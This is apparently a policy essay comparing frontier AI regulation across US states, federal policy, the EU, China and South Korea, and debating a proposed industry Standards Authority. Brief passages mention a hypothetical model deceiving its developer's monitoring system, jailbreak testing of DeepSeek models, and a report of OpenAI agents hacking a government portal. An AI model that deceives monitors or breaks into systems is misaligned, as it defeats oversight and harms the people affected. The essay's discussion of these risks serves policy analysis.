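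The largest addition is in Illinois, where large developers must hire an outside auditor every year from January 2028. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars developers and auditors from holding a financial interest in each other, and bars developers from tying the auditor's pay to the findings. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises without taking notes. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

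The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law, including whether it has followed its own safety framework, but does not have to test the model. If a developer's framework promised to follow the NAAIMES guidance on testing, for example, the auditor would check whether it did. Latham & Watkins expects few qualified auditors at first, since financial auditors may know little about AI safety and AI safety researchers may never have done an audit.

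Lawyers disagree about how closely the three laws align. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them substantially harmonised and, in effect, a national compliance standard. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an emerging patchwork. The first description is more accurate for the threshold and the published reports, though the second has some merit for deadlines, filings and audits.

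None of the three laws expressly requires a developer to report its compute total, although all of them depend on it. New York comes closest, because its new office can decide what else the filed statement must contain and can consider further reporting requirements. California's threshold may also change. Under the enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the state's yearly review of the definition must take account of thresholds in international standards and align with a federal definition where that fits the law's purposes.

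### The federal duty that disappeared

The threshold of 10^26 integer or floating-point operations came from President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023. The order used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the US government powers over industry, to impose reporting requirements on companies training models with more computation than that. They had to tell the federal government about their training plans, who held the finished model's parameters, how those parameters were protected, and the results of adversarial safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10^23 operations.

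In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required quarterly reports on large training runs and computing clusters. President Trump revoked the executive order behind it in January 2025, and the department never finalised the rule. The state laws kept the order's compute threshold and its phrase "integer or floating-point operations", but they do not require a report to the government on each large training run.

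The company's model, trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, would have fallen below the threshold for the general federal duty anyway. A model of that size trained mainly on genetic sequences would have been at 500 times the biological threshold. No current American rule described here has an equivalent biological threshold.

Federal AI testing in the United States is now voluntary. Agreements between NIST's AI centre and major developers focus on risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. A new federal review may build on this work (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Trump AI Innovation and Security Executive Order*, 2026). President Trump ordered that review on 2 June 2026. Agencies had until 1 August to design a framework for developers to engage with the government before release (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier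 Model Framework*, 2026). The order asks some companies to give the government 30 days to examine a model, but imposes no licence or permit (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026). The National Security Agency will run classified benchmarks (Ropes & Gray, *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order*, 2026).

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Illinois requires an outside audit by law, while the accord relies on the companies' promise and does not itself set a legal penalty for breaking it.

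Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law by early December 2026, according to Keith (2026) in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. In July, a Republican and a Democrat in the House introduced the FRONTIER Act, the bill closest to the state laws. It also uses the 10^26 threshold. Its original text would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November its Democratic sponsor released an outline that would let more protective state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The original text might have blocked the Illinois audit requirement, which would probably survive under the outline.

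The bill will lapse unless it passes before the new Congress meets in January. Democrats will then control both chambers, but Trump will keep his veto. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports bipartisan support for mandatory rules on frontier models but describes their scope and timing as uncertain. In December 2025 Trump ordered a Justice Department task force to challenge some state AI laws, and in February 2026 the White House called a Utah bill with the same 10^26 threshold "unfixable". Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill had cleared a state House committee without dissent and then died in the state senate.

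All three state laws allow a federal rule to replace some of their requirements, but on different terms. California and New York may accept compliance with a sufficiently strict federal incident-reporting rule, though New York also requires developers to send it copies of the federal reports. The Illinois agency must designate such rules if they also require independent audits, and a developer can then satisfy the whole state act to the extent that it complies with one. A federal rule that covers only incidents could therefore satisfy the reporting requirements in California and New York but none of the requirements in Illinois.

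### China and South Korea

China has both binding and non-binding documents on AI, which foreigners easily confuse. The binding ones, chiefly the Interim Measures for generative AI services, apply when a company offers such a service to the public in mainland China. Some services need a security assessment and a filing before launch, and providers have duties on content, user protection and labelling afterwards. The model in the example would need the same filing even if its developer had used a thousandth of the compute.

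The other document is the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 from TC260, China's national technical committee for cybersecurity standards. It lists dangers that also worry Western laboratories, such as models that improve themselves, deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments, and it recommends that developers check safety during training. But it is only guidance, and Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that it gives independent evaluators no enforceable right of access to a training run.

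Zhao also explained in an interview that China regulates more than finished products, contrary to a common simplification. The binding measures cover how a provider handles and labels training data, and regulators can inspect that data and the algorithms. The rules apply once a service is offered to the public, but officials can then examine how the developer trained the model. Zhao was describing the rules, not how often officials use these powers. The Framework shows that Chinese officials are more interested in frontier risk than the service rules suggest, but a foreign government that read only the Framework would overestimate China's legal duties in that area.

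South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Developers of models trained with at least 10^26 FLOP must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life and send the results to the science ministry. Other duties don't depend on compute. The company in the example would have to tell Korean users that they were dealing with generative AI, even though its model fell below the safety threshold. The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

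### What one report could settle

Most differences among the American states' rules only create duplicate paperwork. A developer can write one safety framework and one transparency report for all three states. Illinois asks for the summaries in a machine-readable format, but the developer can publish them that way everywhere. If it believes a critical incident has happened, it can send the same short account to all three states within three days, which is twelve days before California's deadline. The registration forms are separate but short.

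The tests under the European and American rules also overlap. A developer could run one set of evaluations for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, give the AI Office a full confidential report, and publish a summary for the states. All three states allow redactions to protect trade secrets and security if the developer explains the redactions and keeps the original for five years.

The Commission includes the compute used to generate private synthetic data in its total, while the state laws do not mention it. Suppose a developer used 9.5 × 10^25 operations for training and 1 × 10^25 to generate such data. The total would be 1.05 × 10^26 under the Commission's method, but on a narrow reading of the state laws it would be 9.5 × 10^25, just below their threshold. Developers could use one worksheet with two subtotals for both, once the states decided whether to count compute used for synthetic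 data.

Incident reports are harder to merge between Europe and the states. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes the death of one person, and the Code's deadlines for a first report range from two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. If a chatbot's bad medical advice contributed to one death, the developer might have to report it to the EU but not to California, where a single death generally counts only if it resulted from loss of control of the model or from tampering with or theft of its parameters. If a model deceived its developer's monitoring system and greatly raised the risk of catastrophe, but had not yet hurt anybody, the incident would be reportable in all three states but would not meet the European definition. Even with a common form, the developer would have to watch for both kinds of event.

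Some duties need separate work. Sampling a model's answers for prohibited content, as China requires, does not test whether the model would help with biological weapons. An Illinois audit checks whether a company kept its promises, which a benchmark score cannot establish. The European compute notice is a forecast that developers may have to file before training begins, when there is no model to test. Results from the National Security Agency's classified benchmarks could not simply go into a European report, even if the formats matched.

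The rules also differ on what counts as releasing an open-weight model. Zhao says that publishing a model's parameters may not clearly count as providing a service under China's rules. California's definition of deployment covers making a model available for others to copy or modify. A Chinese developer that published the weights of a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, and ran no chatbot, might have nothing to file in China yet still have to publish a transparency report under California law.

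## Who gains and who pays under a common standard?

A common standard saves the most money for developers that would otherwise meet several different ones. Suppose five countries each require a safety test that costs $1 million per model, and a common test, more thorough than any of the five, costs $1.5 million. A developer that sells in all five countries would save $3.5 million per model, while one that sells only at home would pay $500,000 more. This pattern is probably general, because a test that several governments accept usually has to satisfy the strictest of them.

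### Gains and costs

Easier market access could matter most to small exporters. Large developers can afford lawyers in every country, but a company of thirty people may stay out of a country because it can't work out the rules. A single report accepted in many countries would help it enter.

Comparable results help anyone choosing between models, such as the ministries and banks that buy them. They help most where a government has no testers of its own and relies on what the seller publishes. Developers benefit only if their models compare well.

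Earlier warning benefits people whether or not they paid for the test. If British testers found that a model could plan an attack on a power grid and reported it in a common format, officials in Ghana could act on the finding without repeating the work. Each government therefore has some reason to leave the testing to others, even under a common standard.

Testing takes staff and computing time, and it exposes secrets on both sides. Developers worry that close access will reveal how a model works. Testers usually reach a closed model through its owner's servers, so the owner can read their questions. In a paper described in MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), Andrew Trask of OpenMined and his coauthors say they know of no outside evaluator that has ever received a frontier model's parameters in readable form to keep a benchmark private.

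The delay caused by an evaluation can cost a developer more than the evaluation itself. If a developer expects a model to earn $1 billion in its first year, a 30-day wait puts about $82 million at stake. The developer loses most of that only if customers go to a rival in the meantime, so a wait that applies to every competitor costs each of them less.

Redesign costs depend on how a developer's models already work. A rule that models must reason in plain language would cost nothing for a developer whose models already do so, but it could cost a great deal for one whose models reason in a form that people can't read.

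A standard that requires fixes after release may amount to a ban on open-weight models, because a developer can't recall or repair copies that people have already downloaded, however much it spends. According to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), more than 200 companies, including Nvidia and Amazon, signed a letter in July 2026 that appeared designed to head off US limits on these models. The signatories argued that closed models can also fail, in ways outsiders can't detect. Openness also makes testing easier, because an institute can run the model on its own machines without asking permission or revealing its test questions.

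| Party | Main gains | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Large developers | One set of tests for many markets | Delay, disclosure to testers |
| Small developers | Cheaper entry to foreign markets | Fixed costs on little revenue |
| Open-weight developers | Outside tests that need no permission | Duties to fix or withdraw a model after release |
| States with frontier laboratories | Earlier warning, influence over the rules | Expert staff, exposure of secret tests |
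| States that only buy AI | Results they could not produce themselves | Dependence on other countries' tests |

Published cost estimates cover little of the question of who gains and who pays. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, and verification another €3,000 to €7,500, for a total of 5 to 9 per cent of the system's value. The supporting study added €193,000 to €330,000 for a company that had to set up a quality-management system from scratch. That expense would be a much heavier burden for a firm with one product than for a firm that could spread it over fifty.

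Those estimates don't cover frontier models, and neither the EU nor California seems to have published official figures for them. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield of Cambridge expects compliance to be a small fraction of development costs, since only a few very rich companies can afford a frontier training run. That is plausible, but he gives no figure. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, an opinion piece in The American Conservative, makes the unverified claim that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. If it is true, the $200 million a year would equal 40 per cent of the revenue of a company at California's $500 million threshold, so Belfield's "small fraction" may not hold for the smallest companies that such a law covers in full. Figures for the cost of delay and of leaked secrets are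 even harder to find.

### The plan for a Standards Authority

The sharpest dispute over who gains is among developers. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which is funded by US stockbrokers and polices them under the supervision of a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

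The body Hassabis proposed would choose the benchmarks that define a frontier model and revise its tests perhaps every quarter. At first, developers would voluntarily share frontier models up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. The rule could also cover foreign and open models, but models below the frontier would be exempt. Hassabis expected most of the money to come from industry, because the body would have to hire excellent researchers and buy a lot of computing time. He wanted independent experts and open-source representatives on the board, but he didn't specify fees, the number of seats or voting rules.

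Several of his rivals liked the idea. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI called it thoughtful and Elon Musk called it a good starting point. Microsoft's chief executive also endorsed it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted something stronger. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he favoured a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with the power from its first day to block a release. All three laboratory heads wanted the United States to set the terms.

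Hassabis hoped to have his proposed watchdog running by the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, reports that the White House drafted an order for a public-private regulator, but the effort stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia publicly objected to new regulation. It adds that officials told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first. The three had already been holding working-group meetings since July, and Altman thought the laboratories had to create a standards body even without government support (etnet's *Anthropic、OpenAI及Google擬合作成立AI產業安全標準機構* (2026)). OpenAI confirmed the joint work on 15 September (The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an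 AI standards body* (2026)).

The body is tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Second-hand accounts conflict on whether it already exists. The original report, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, describes a planned body without government oversight, which the companies hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Four days later, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) still described it as a plan and noted that nobody had set out its enforcement powers. It had therefore not launched by late September, and there is no good evidence that it has since.

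The working group wants the Authority to support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, spell out how laboratories should keep their voluntary promises, and certify auditors. It hasn't decided whether the Authority should run tests itself. Some members do not think the government's testing centre has the resources to keep up. The group hasn't settled the membership terms either. Meta and many open-weight developers are not expected in the first round of assessments, 李 reports, but the Authority's standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough.

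The plan no longer has the features that make FINRA a regulator. American brokers who deal with the public generally have to join FINRA, and the SEC can reject its rules. A private Authority could only embarrass or expel a member, at least until a law referred to its standards.

### Cohere's objection

Aidan Gomez runs Cohere, a Canadian AI company that sells mainly to businesses and governments. In Cohere's September 2026 post *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, he agreed that AI needs guardrails but called the leading laboratories a "cartel". He objected to a few dominant companies writing the world's safety rules, deciding how fast the technology advances and asking for exemptions from competition law.

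Gomez offered two precedents. In 1975 the SEC needed reliable bond ratings and gave official status to three rating agencies, without publishing how another firm could qualify. Twenty-five years later, there were still only three. The companies that issued the bonds paid for the ratings, and the agencies went on to give top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the 2008 financial crisis. The second was a 1985 European exemption from competition rules for carmakers, who had argued that they needed control over who could sell and service cars because cars were complex and safety-critical.

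The rating agencies are a good warning for the Authority, which plans to certify auditors whom AI developers would presumably pay. But a public regulator created the closed list of rating agencies. *Silicon Valley shouldn't self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026) reports that Gomez prefers an arrangement in which the public and governments lead and industry advises, and this could also produce a closed list. Published criteria and a right of appeal would protect newcomers better than changing who runs the list.

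Cohere has its own interest in the argument. It sells AI that customers can run under their own control, and it signed a merger agreement with the German company Aleph Alpha that values the pair at about $20 billion, according to Observer's *Inside Cohere's $20 Billion Sovereignty Bet, With Co-Founder Nick Frosst* (2026). Governments that distrust American laboratories are good customers for it. Under Hassabis's plan, Cohere might not have to submit its models if they fell below the frontier. But Hassabis expects the "Frontier Lab" label to carry prestige, so Cohere could still lose sales if customers such as banks prefer a supplier that has it.

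The laboratories' defenders can point out that three rivals have little reason to test one another's models leniently, that companies rather than taxpayers pay for the testing, and that the people who know how to test these systems mostly work in or near the industry. Government testing is also unstable. The director of the US testing centre resigned in July after about three months.

FINRA's record should worry them, though. Kahn cites a former enforcement chief who thought its fines were too low, because some large brokers found it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply. In its first year with the power to label risky brokerages "restricted", FINRA labelled none, although SLCG, a consultancy, identified at least 13 that it thought qualified. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, accepted the practical case for starting with a voluntary scheme but wanted independent audits of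 compliance and a clear path to mandatory rules.

The choice of tests poses a less visible danger. Abdu and Jacobs, in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, observe that evaluations look neutral even when the companies under scrutiny help to design and market them, and that this is shifting power in AI policymaking. The threshold for full testing could also shift power. Suppose full testing costs $10 million a year. That is 0.1 per cent of revenue for a leader with $10 billion and 10 per cent for a challenger with $100 million. The leader comes out ahead if the cost drives even a small share of customers its way, so it has a reason to set the threshold low enough to include the challenger, a strategy economists call raising rivals' costs.

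The word "cartel" still overstates the evidence. A cartel restricts output or fixes prices, and a testing body that exempts smaller models needn't do either. Gomez's argument is strongest on membership. If Meta and the open-weight developers stay outside while three competitors write the standards, they will have no say in rules they may later have to pay to follow.

### Is it legal for competitors to agree?

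The main US antitrust law, the Sherman Act, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts have long tolerated private standards that improve products and aren't used to shut rivals out. An agreement to develop AI more slowly is much riskier legally, because it can look like an agreement to produce less.

Four consumers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies illegally agreed to slow development, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). They based the complaint on the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one, according to Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026). The suit concerns the slowdown,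 not the Authority, and the allegation doesn't establish that the companies made an agreement.

Hassabis's plan would let the standards body coordinate a slowdown among the laboratories if the danger seemed serious enough. An Authority that only wrote tests would be much easier to defend under antitrust law. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* finds only partial protection in existing law, including the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. Congress extended that act to standards bodies in 2004, but the extension doesn't cover the companies that take part in them. To qualify, a body must also be open, balance the interests of those affected and hear appeals. The three laboratories therefore have a legal as well as a diplomatic reason to give competitors like Cohere a real role.

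### When other countries copy a rule

A state gains when others adopt its rule because its developers have already adapted to it, its auditors can sell their experience abroad, and its officials know how to interpret it. In the bargaining model, this gain is the larger payoff a state receives when the shared standard is its own. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named one version of this the "Brussels effect", in which companies that want to sell in the EU's large market follow its rules everywhere because making separate products costs more. Foreign legislatures may later copy the rules, partly because their own companies already comply.

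AI partly fits this pattern because developers usually sell the same model in many countries, so testing a model for the European market also produces knowledge about the version Americans use. Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung predicted in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that parts of the EU's regime would spread beyond the EU through both companies and legislatures.

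Europe has so far had more visible influence on developers' procedures than on other governments' thresholds. Several American developers signed the EU's code of practice, which suggests that the EU can influence how they test. But New York, Illinois and South Korea chose the compute threshold in the old US executive order over the EU's lower one. Companies can also treat the EU as a separate market, as Meta did when its licence for its 2024 multimodal Llama models denied companies and individuals based in the EU the right to use them.

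The United States could have a similar effect if Hassabis's tests became compulsory, since foreign developers would have to pass them to reach American users. Kahn compares this with medicines, where many countries rely on the US Food and Drug Administration's decisions. Smaller states would save the cost of testing but would also adopt American judgements about what counts as dangerous. The tests would not cover a military model that was never sold in the United States.

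### When the tester's country also competes

In September 2025 NIST's testing centre CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, and the best American model did better on almost all of them. When testers used a common method of getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. CAISI also reported that one American model cost 35 per cent less on average for similar performance, and that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate Chinese government narratives. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the report as proof that American AI dominates and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous.

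Eric Hartford, an open-source developer, replied in *The Demonization of DeepSeek* (2025) that the report offered no evidence of backdoors, spyware or stolen data. He was right that weak safeguards are different from sabotage, but that doesn't make the 94 per cent figure wrong. A company that connects a model to its email should want to know that figure.

A foreign official could rely on some of these findings more than others. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so anyone with enough computing power can repeat the attack and count the answers. The cost comparison depends on which American model CAISI chose and on prices that change every few months. The test for government narratives depends on whose account of events the tester treats as accurate, and China's list of forbidden content has the same problem. CAISI also used some private questions, which outsiders couldn't check.

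The commercial conflict has since sharpened. After the Chinese company Moonshot released a model close to the best American ones in July 2026, the US treasury secretary announced an investigation into whether Chinese developers had stolen American companies' intellectual property, Kahn reports. Even if CAISI's testers are honest, Chinese officials will read their results as coming from a competitor, just as Americans would read a Chinese test of an OpenAI model. Two inexpensive measures would help both sides. Markers could score answers without knowing which model wrote them, and institutes in countries without a competing laboratory could repeat the most important tests.

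### Countries that only buy AI

A common standard is worth much less to a country without a frontier laboratory if the tests don't cover the languages its people use. Safeguards were uneven across languages in the international network's joint test, so a pass in English could mislead a health ministry whose patients write in siSwati.

A test has to be translated only once, and every country that uses it could share the cost. Translating 600 questions into nine more languages, at a hypothetical $20 per question for each language, would cost $108,000. The tester also has to pay to run the test on each model. With ten languages and five attempts per question, that takes 30,000 answers, which would cost $15,000 at 50 cents each. Testing an agent on 200 tasks at $20 per attempt would cost $200,000 for the same number of languages and attempts. These sums are small for the United States but could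 be large for an institute with five employees.

An institute that tests an open-weight model avoids the developer's fees but needs hardware. The parameters of Mistral Large 4 take up 2.1 trillion bytes at two bytes each, so an institute would need at least 27 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory apiece just to hold the model. Storing the parameters at half the precision would halve the number of chips but might change the results.

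Eswatini's standards authority and AICE Africa, an organisation that promotes AI governance, launched a safety and standards centre in October 2026. They propose a laboratory that would test systems against international standards while accounting for African languages, data and infrastructure, according to allAfrica's *Eswatini, Aice Africa to Establish Ai Safety Centre*. AICE Africa's chief executive wants the continent to rely less on outside institutions to assess AI systems. The partners also plan shared assessment methods and a baseline report for regulators (The Standard's *Africa seeks control of AI safety as Eswatini launches standards centre*). The laboratory is still only a proposal, and certification will have to wait for validated methods and trained staff.

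### Sharing the costs and the benefits

Shared test facilities look like the best value for these countries. Ten governments could pay for one cluster of chips and one set of translations, then each run the tests that mattered to them. Developers would send unreleased models to fewer places. However, the country hosting a facility could restrict access or favour its own companies. A method that Trask and colleagues demonstrated in August 2026 might reduce the need for trust. Their "double-blind" evaluation of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, was meant to keep the questions secret from the developer and the model's parameters secret from the evaluator. One run on a small model doesn't show that the method is ready for frontier models.

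Fees scaled to size would help small developers but give the largest payer more leverage. Suppose the Standards Authority had ten members and spent $100 million a year. Equal fees would be $10 million each. If fees were proportional to revenue, a member with half the group's revenue would pay $50 million and one with 1 per cent would pay $1 million. The largest member could then threaten to leave with half the budget. A government could reduce this risk by collecting the fees itself and fixing them several years ahead. Votes also shouldn't depend on how much a member pays. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), which responds to a similar offer the companies made to the G7 in June, recommends that governments and civil society help write the standards.

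Phased duties give developers time to hire staff and build records. They are a poor way to spare small companies from tests for dangerous capabilities, because a model that helps someone make a weapon is just as dangerous when a start-up builds it. A common standard could phase in paperwork and fees by company size, and testing by the model's abilities. California's law makes roughly this distinction with its separate thresholds for compute and revenue.

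Belfield's proposal goes further by offering states benefits in return for compliance. Besides monitoring safeguards, his International AI Agency would promote research and share access to AI. A companion agreement would let countries import the most advanced chips only if the agency had certified their rules for frontier AI. A country with no AI laboratory would then have a reason to join, just as many states without nuclear weapons accepted inspections partly in return for access to civilian nuclear technology.

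Chip access is a strong incentive for a country that wants data centres. It is a weaker incentive for a country that can't afford the chips and would need computing time, training or money instead. The incentive also weakens if a country can buy good chips from a supplier outside the agreement. Belfield notes that his plans would be much less persuasive if frontier training stopped depending on ever more computing power.

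Getting poorer states to believe the promise is the harder problem. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models. Anthropic switched them off for everybody that evening and began restoring access on 1 July, after the department had lifted the order. Nolan (2026) reported that month that Gomez was already warning that renting AI from foreign providers is a national security risk. A government that gave up its own tests in return for American models or chips would want guarantees that outlast one administration. Computers on its own territory, testers on its own payroll and open weights it has already downloaded would be harder to take back.

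## What is the case for leaving the rules to each state?

A government can help others test AI models and still refuse to adopt a common rule for regulating them. Japan took this position in November 2026, after France hosted an online meeting on AI security. The meeting produced a joint text, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Its supporters promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, backed by common technical standards and methods. Seven companies took part, including OpenAI and Anthropic, but the French announcement gave no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews (2026).

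Japan did not sign the text. Its prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told the meeting that she shared the goal of safe frontier AI but that states could pursue it in different ways, including in how they monitor models. Her statement, reproduced in ASCII.jp's *高市首相、フロンティアAIの「制御の喪失」リスクに言及* (2026), also offered closer cooperation on assessing risks and sharing information.

### Methods that are still changing

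Elbalad News' *رئيسة وزراء اليابان تدعو إلى تعاون دولي لمواجهة التحديات الأمنية للذكاء الاصطناعي* reports that Minoru Kihara, Japan's chief cabinet secretary, said his government should not prejudge any particular approach at this stage. The best argument for his caution is that a worldwide rule is hard to correct. For example, the case for leaving post-training out of a compute count went out of date within about a year. A government that had left it out could have changed its own rule alone. If ten governments had to approve the change, and each independently had a 90 per cent chance of doing so within a year, there would be only a 35 per cent chance that all ten would approve it in that time.

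A fixed test procedure would probably age faster than a compute count, given how much GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depended on the harness.

Negotiators can allow for some of this by letting a standard lapse after two years unless members renew it, or by letting a majority amend it. They can also require testers to report their settings without fixing what the settings should be. The Paris Call promises methods that "keep pace with advances in frontier model capabilities", though this would be hard to organise. Kihara's argument is a good reason not to fix a harness or a capability threshold worldwide, but it is a weak objection to a common unit of compute or a common list of settings to disclose. Japan has already helped to lead one of the international network's joint tests.

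### What governments learn from each other

Keith reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah's House of Representatives, defends state AI laws as "laboratories of democracy". Nobody yet knows whether audits, incident reports or tests before release improve safety most. If the yearly audits in Illinois uncover broken promises that officials elsewhere missed, other states can adopt the same audits, and if the audits turn out to be expensive and useless, only Illinois will have made the mistake.

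Governments copy one another, but American states have so far learned little from the results of each other's AI laws. New York rewrote its law to resemble California's only about six months after California's passed, too soon for much evidence of how well California's worked. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits against it by Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complained that the new version dropped important testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Other states could learn from Colorado that a strict law attracts lawsuits, but not whether its testing requirements would have made people safer.

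A better example is the testing institutes' joint exercise, which showed that automated judges were unevenly reliable. In later guidance, the network told testers to check that reliability. The institutes could spot the problem because they had given the same prompts to the same models.

Experiments with frontier rules face two further difficulties. Developers usually sell the same model everywhere, so if Californian law leads a developer to add a safeguard, Texans get it too, and nobody can compare people who have it with people who don't. Catastrophes are also too rare for a count of them to show reliably which rules work better. Suppose five places with weak rules each have a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophe every year, and five places with strict rules each have a 0.5 per cent chance. If these chances are independent, the probability of no catastrophe in ten years is 61 per cent for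 the weak group and 78 per cent for the strict group. There is a 47 per cent chance that neither group has one, in which case their governments might wrongly conclude that the stricter rules made no difference.

States can still learn from things that happen often, such as near misses, late reports and audit costs, provided they count them the same way. If the EU received 40 incident reports in a year and California received five, the gap might only reflect their different definitions of an incident. Fiefia has a strong argument for letting states choose different duties, but states would learn much more from those experiments if they shared definitions and measurements.

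### Whose voters decide?

President Trump made the case for national control at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. "We oppose any form of globalist regulation," he told the other leaders, as quoted in Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. He called AI almost completely good but said its bad elements needed careful management. His main worry was that rules would stifle the technology, and he has warned before that international governance could hold the United States back in its race with China.

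A better argument for his position than the one he gave is that testers can estimate how often a model gives dangerous advice, but can't determine how much danger is worth accepting for a given benefit. A country with few doctors might sensibly accept diagnostic software that a country with plenty would reject. Voters can remove a legislator who makes that choice badly, but not a foreign standards committee. They also seem to care about the subject. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll from the November midterms in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their vote.

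The weakness of this argument is that AI can also harm people who had no vote on the risk. Daily Sabah reports that OpenAI's agents hacked into an Australian government portal, and Australians had no vote on the safeguards American law required. If a catastrophe hurt everyone equally, a country with 4 per cent of the world's people would suffer 4 per cent of the harm, though its companies might have collected most of the profit. Its voters could therefore reasonably approve a risk that everyone else would refuse.

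Other leaders at APEC wanted more cooperation. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called the lack of global governance an "enormous risk". China's president, Xi Jinping, urged the United States and China to coordinate on keeping AI under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry reported that Trump also called for cooperation on "super intelligence" in his talks with Xi, but its account describes no agreed safety mechanism.

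The risk to foreigners gives other countries a strong claim to know what a developer's tests found, but a weaker claim to decide how the developer's home government responds. Trump's words don't clearly rule out sharing test results while keeping control of the response. He objected to regulation, and his government's standards institute has helped write the international network's testing guidance.

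### What has to stay secret?

Another argument for discretion is that some evaluations need to stay secret, as reflected in the Trump administration's plan for the National Security Agency to run classified benchmarks. A test of whether a model can attack a power grid might rely on a software flaw that the agency knows about but nobody has fixed. Publishing the question would help attackers, and publishing a high score would show them which model to use. Trade negotiators accepted the general point decades ago in the WTO's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, under which no member has to provide information if it considers that disclosure would harm its essential security interests.

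This justifies secrecy about questions and some results, but rarely about the whole method. The agency could say, without describing any task, that it allowed five attempts per task, gave the model a code editor and scored cheating as failure, and that the score had a margin of error of 4 percentage points. An allied government that later received the score in confidence would know how to interpret it, though it still couldn't judge the questions.

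The Paris Call draws a line of this kind, since only non-sensitive results would go into its public directory, Libnanews reports. But under the WTO's wording, each government decides for itself what is sensitive. A government could use that freedom to hide a bad result for one of its own companies. Governments could partly remedy this by disclosing that they had tested a model, and for what kind of danger, even when they withheld the score.

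### Too low, or written by somebody else

Alan Butler, who runs EPIC, worries that a common rule will replace better local ones. When the White House proposed a national framework for AI law in March 2026, EPIC called it "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems". The danger is greater in an international negotiation, where the government that wants the weakest rules can refuse to sign until the others accept them.

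Butler told the panel that Congress should find the strongest protections in state law and match them, so he doesn't oppose common rules in general. A common minimum that states could exceed would meet most of his objection.

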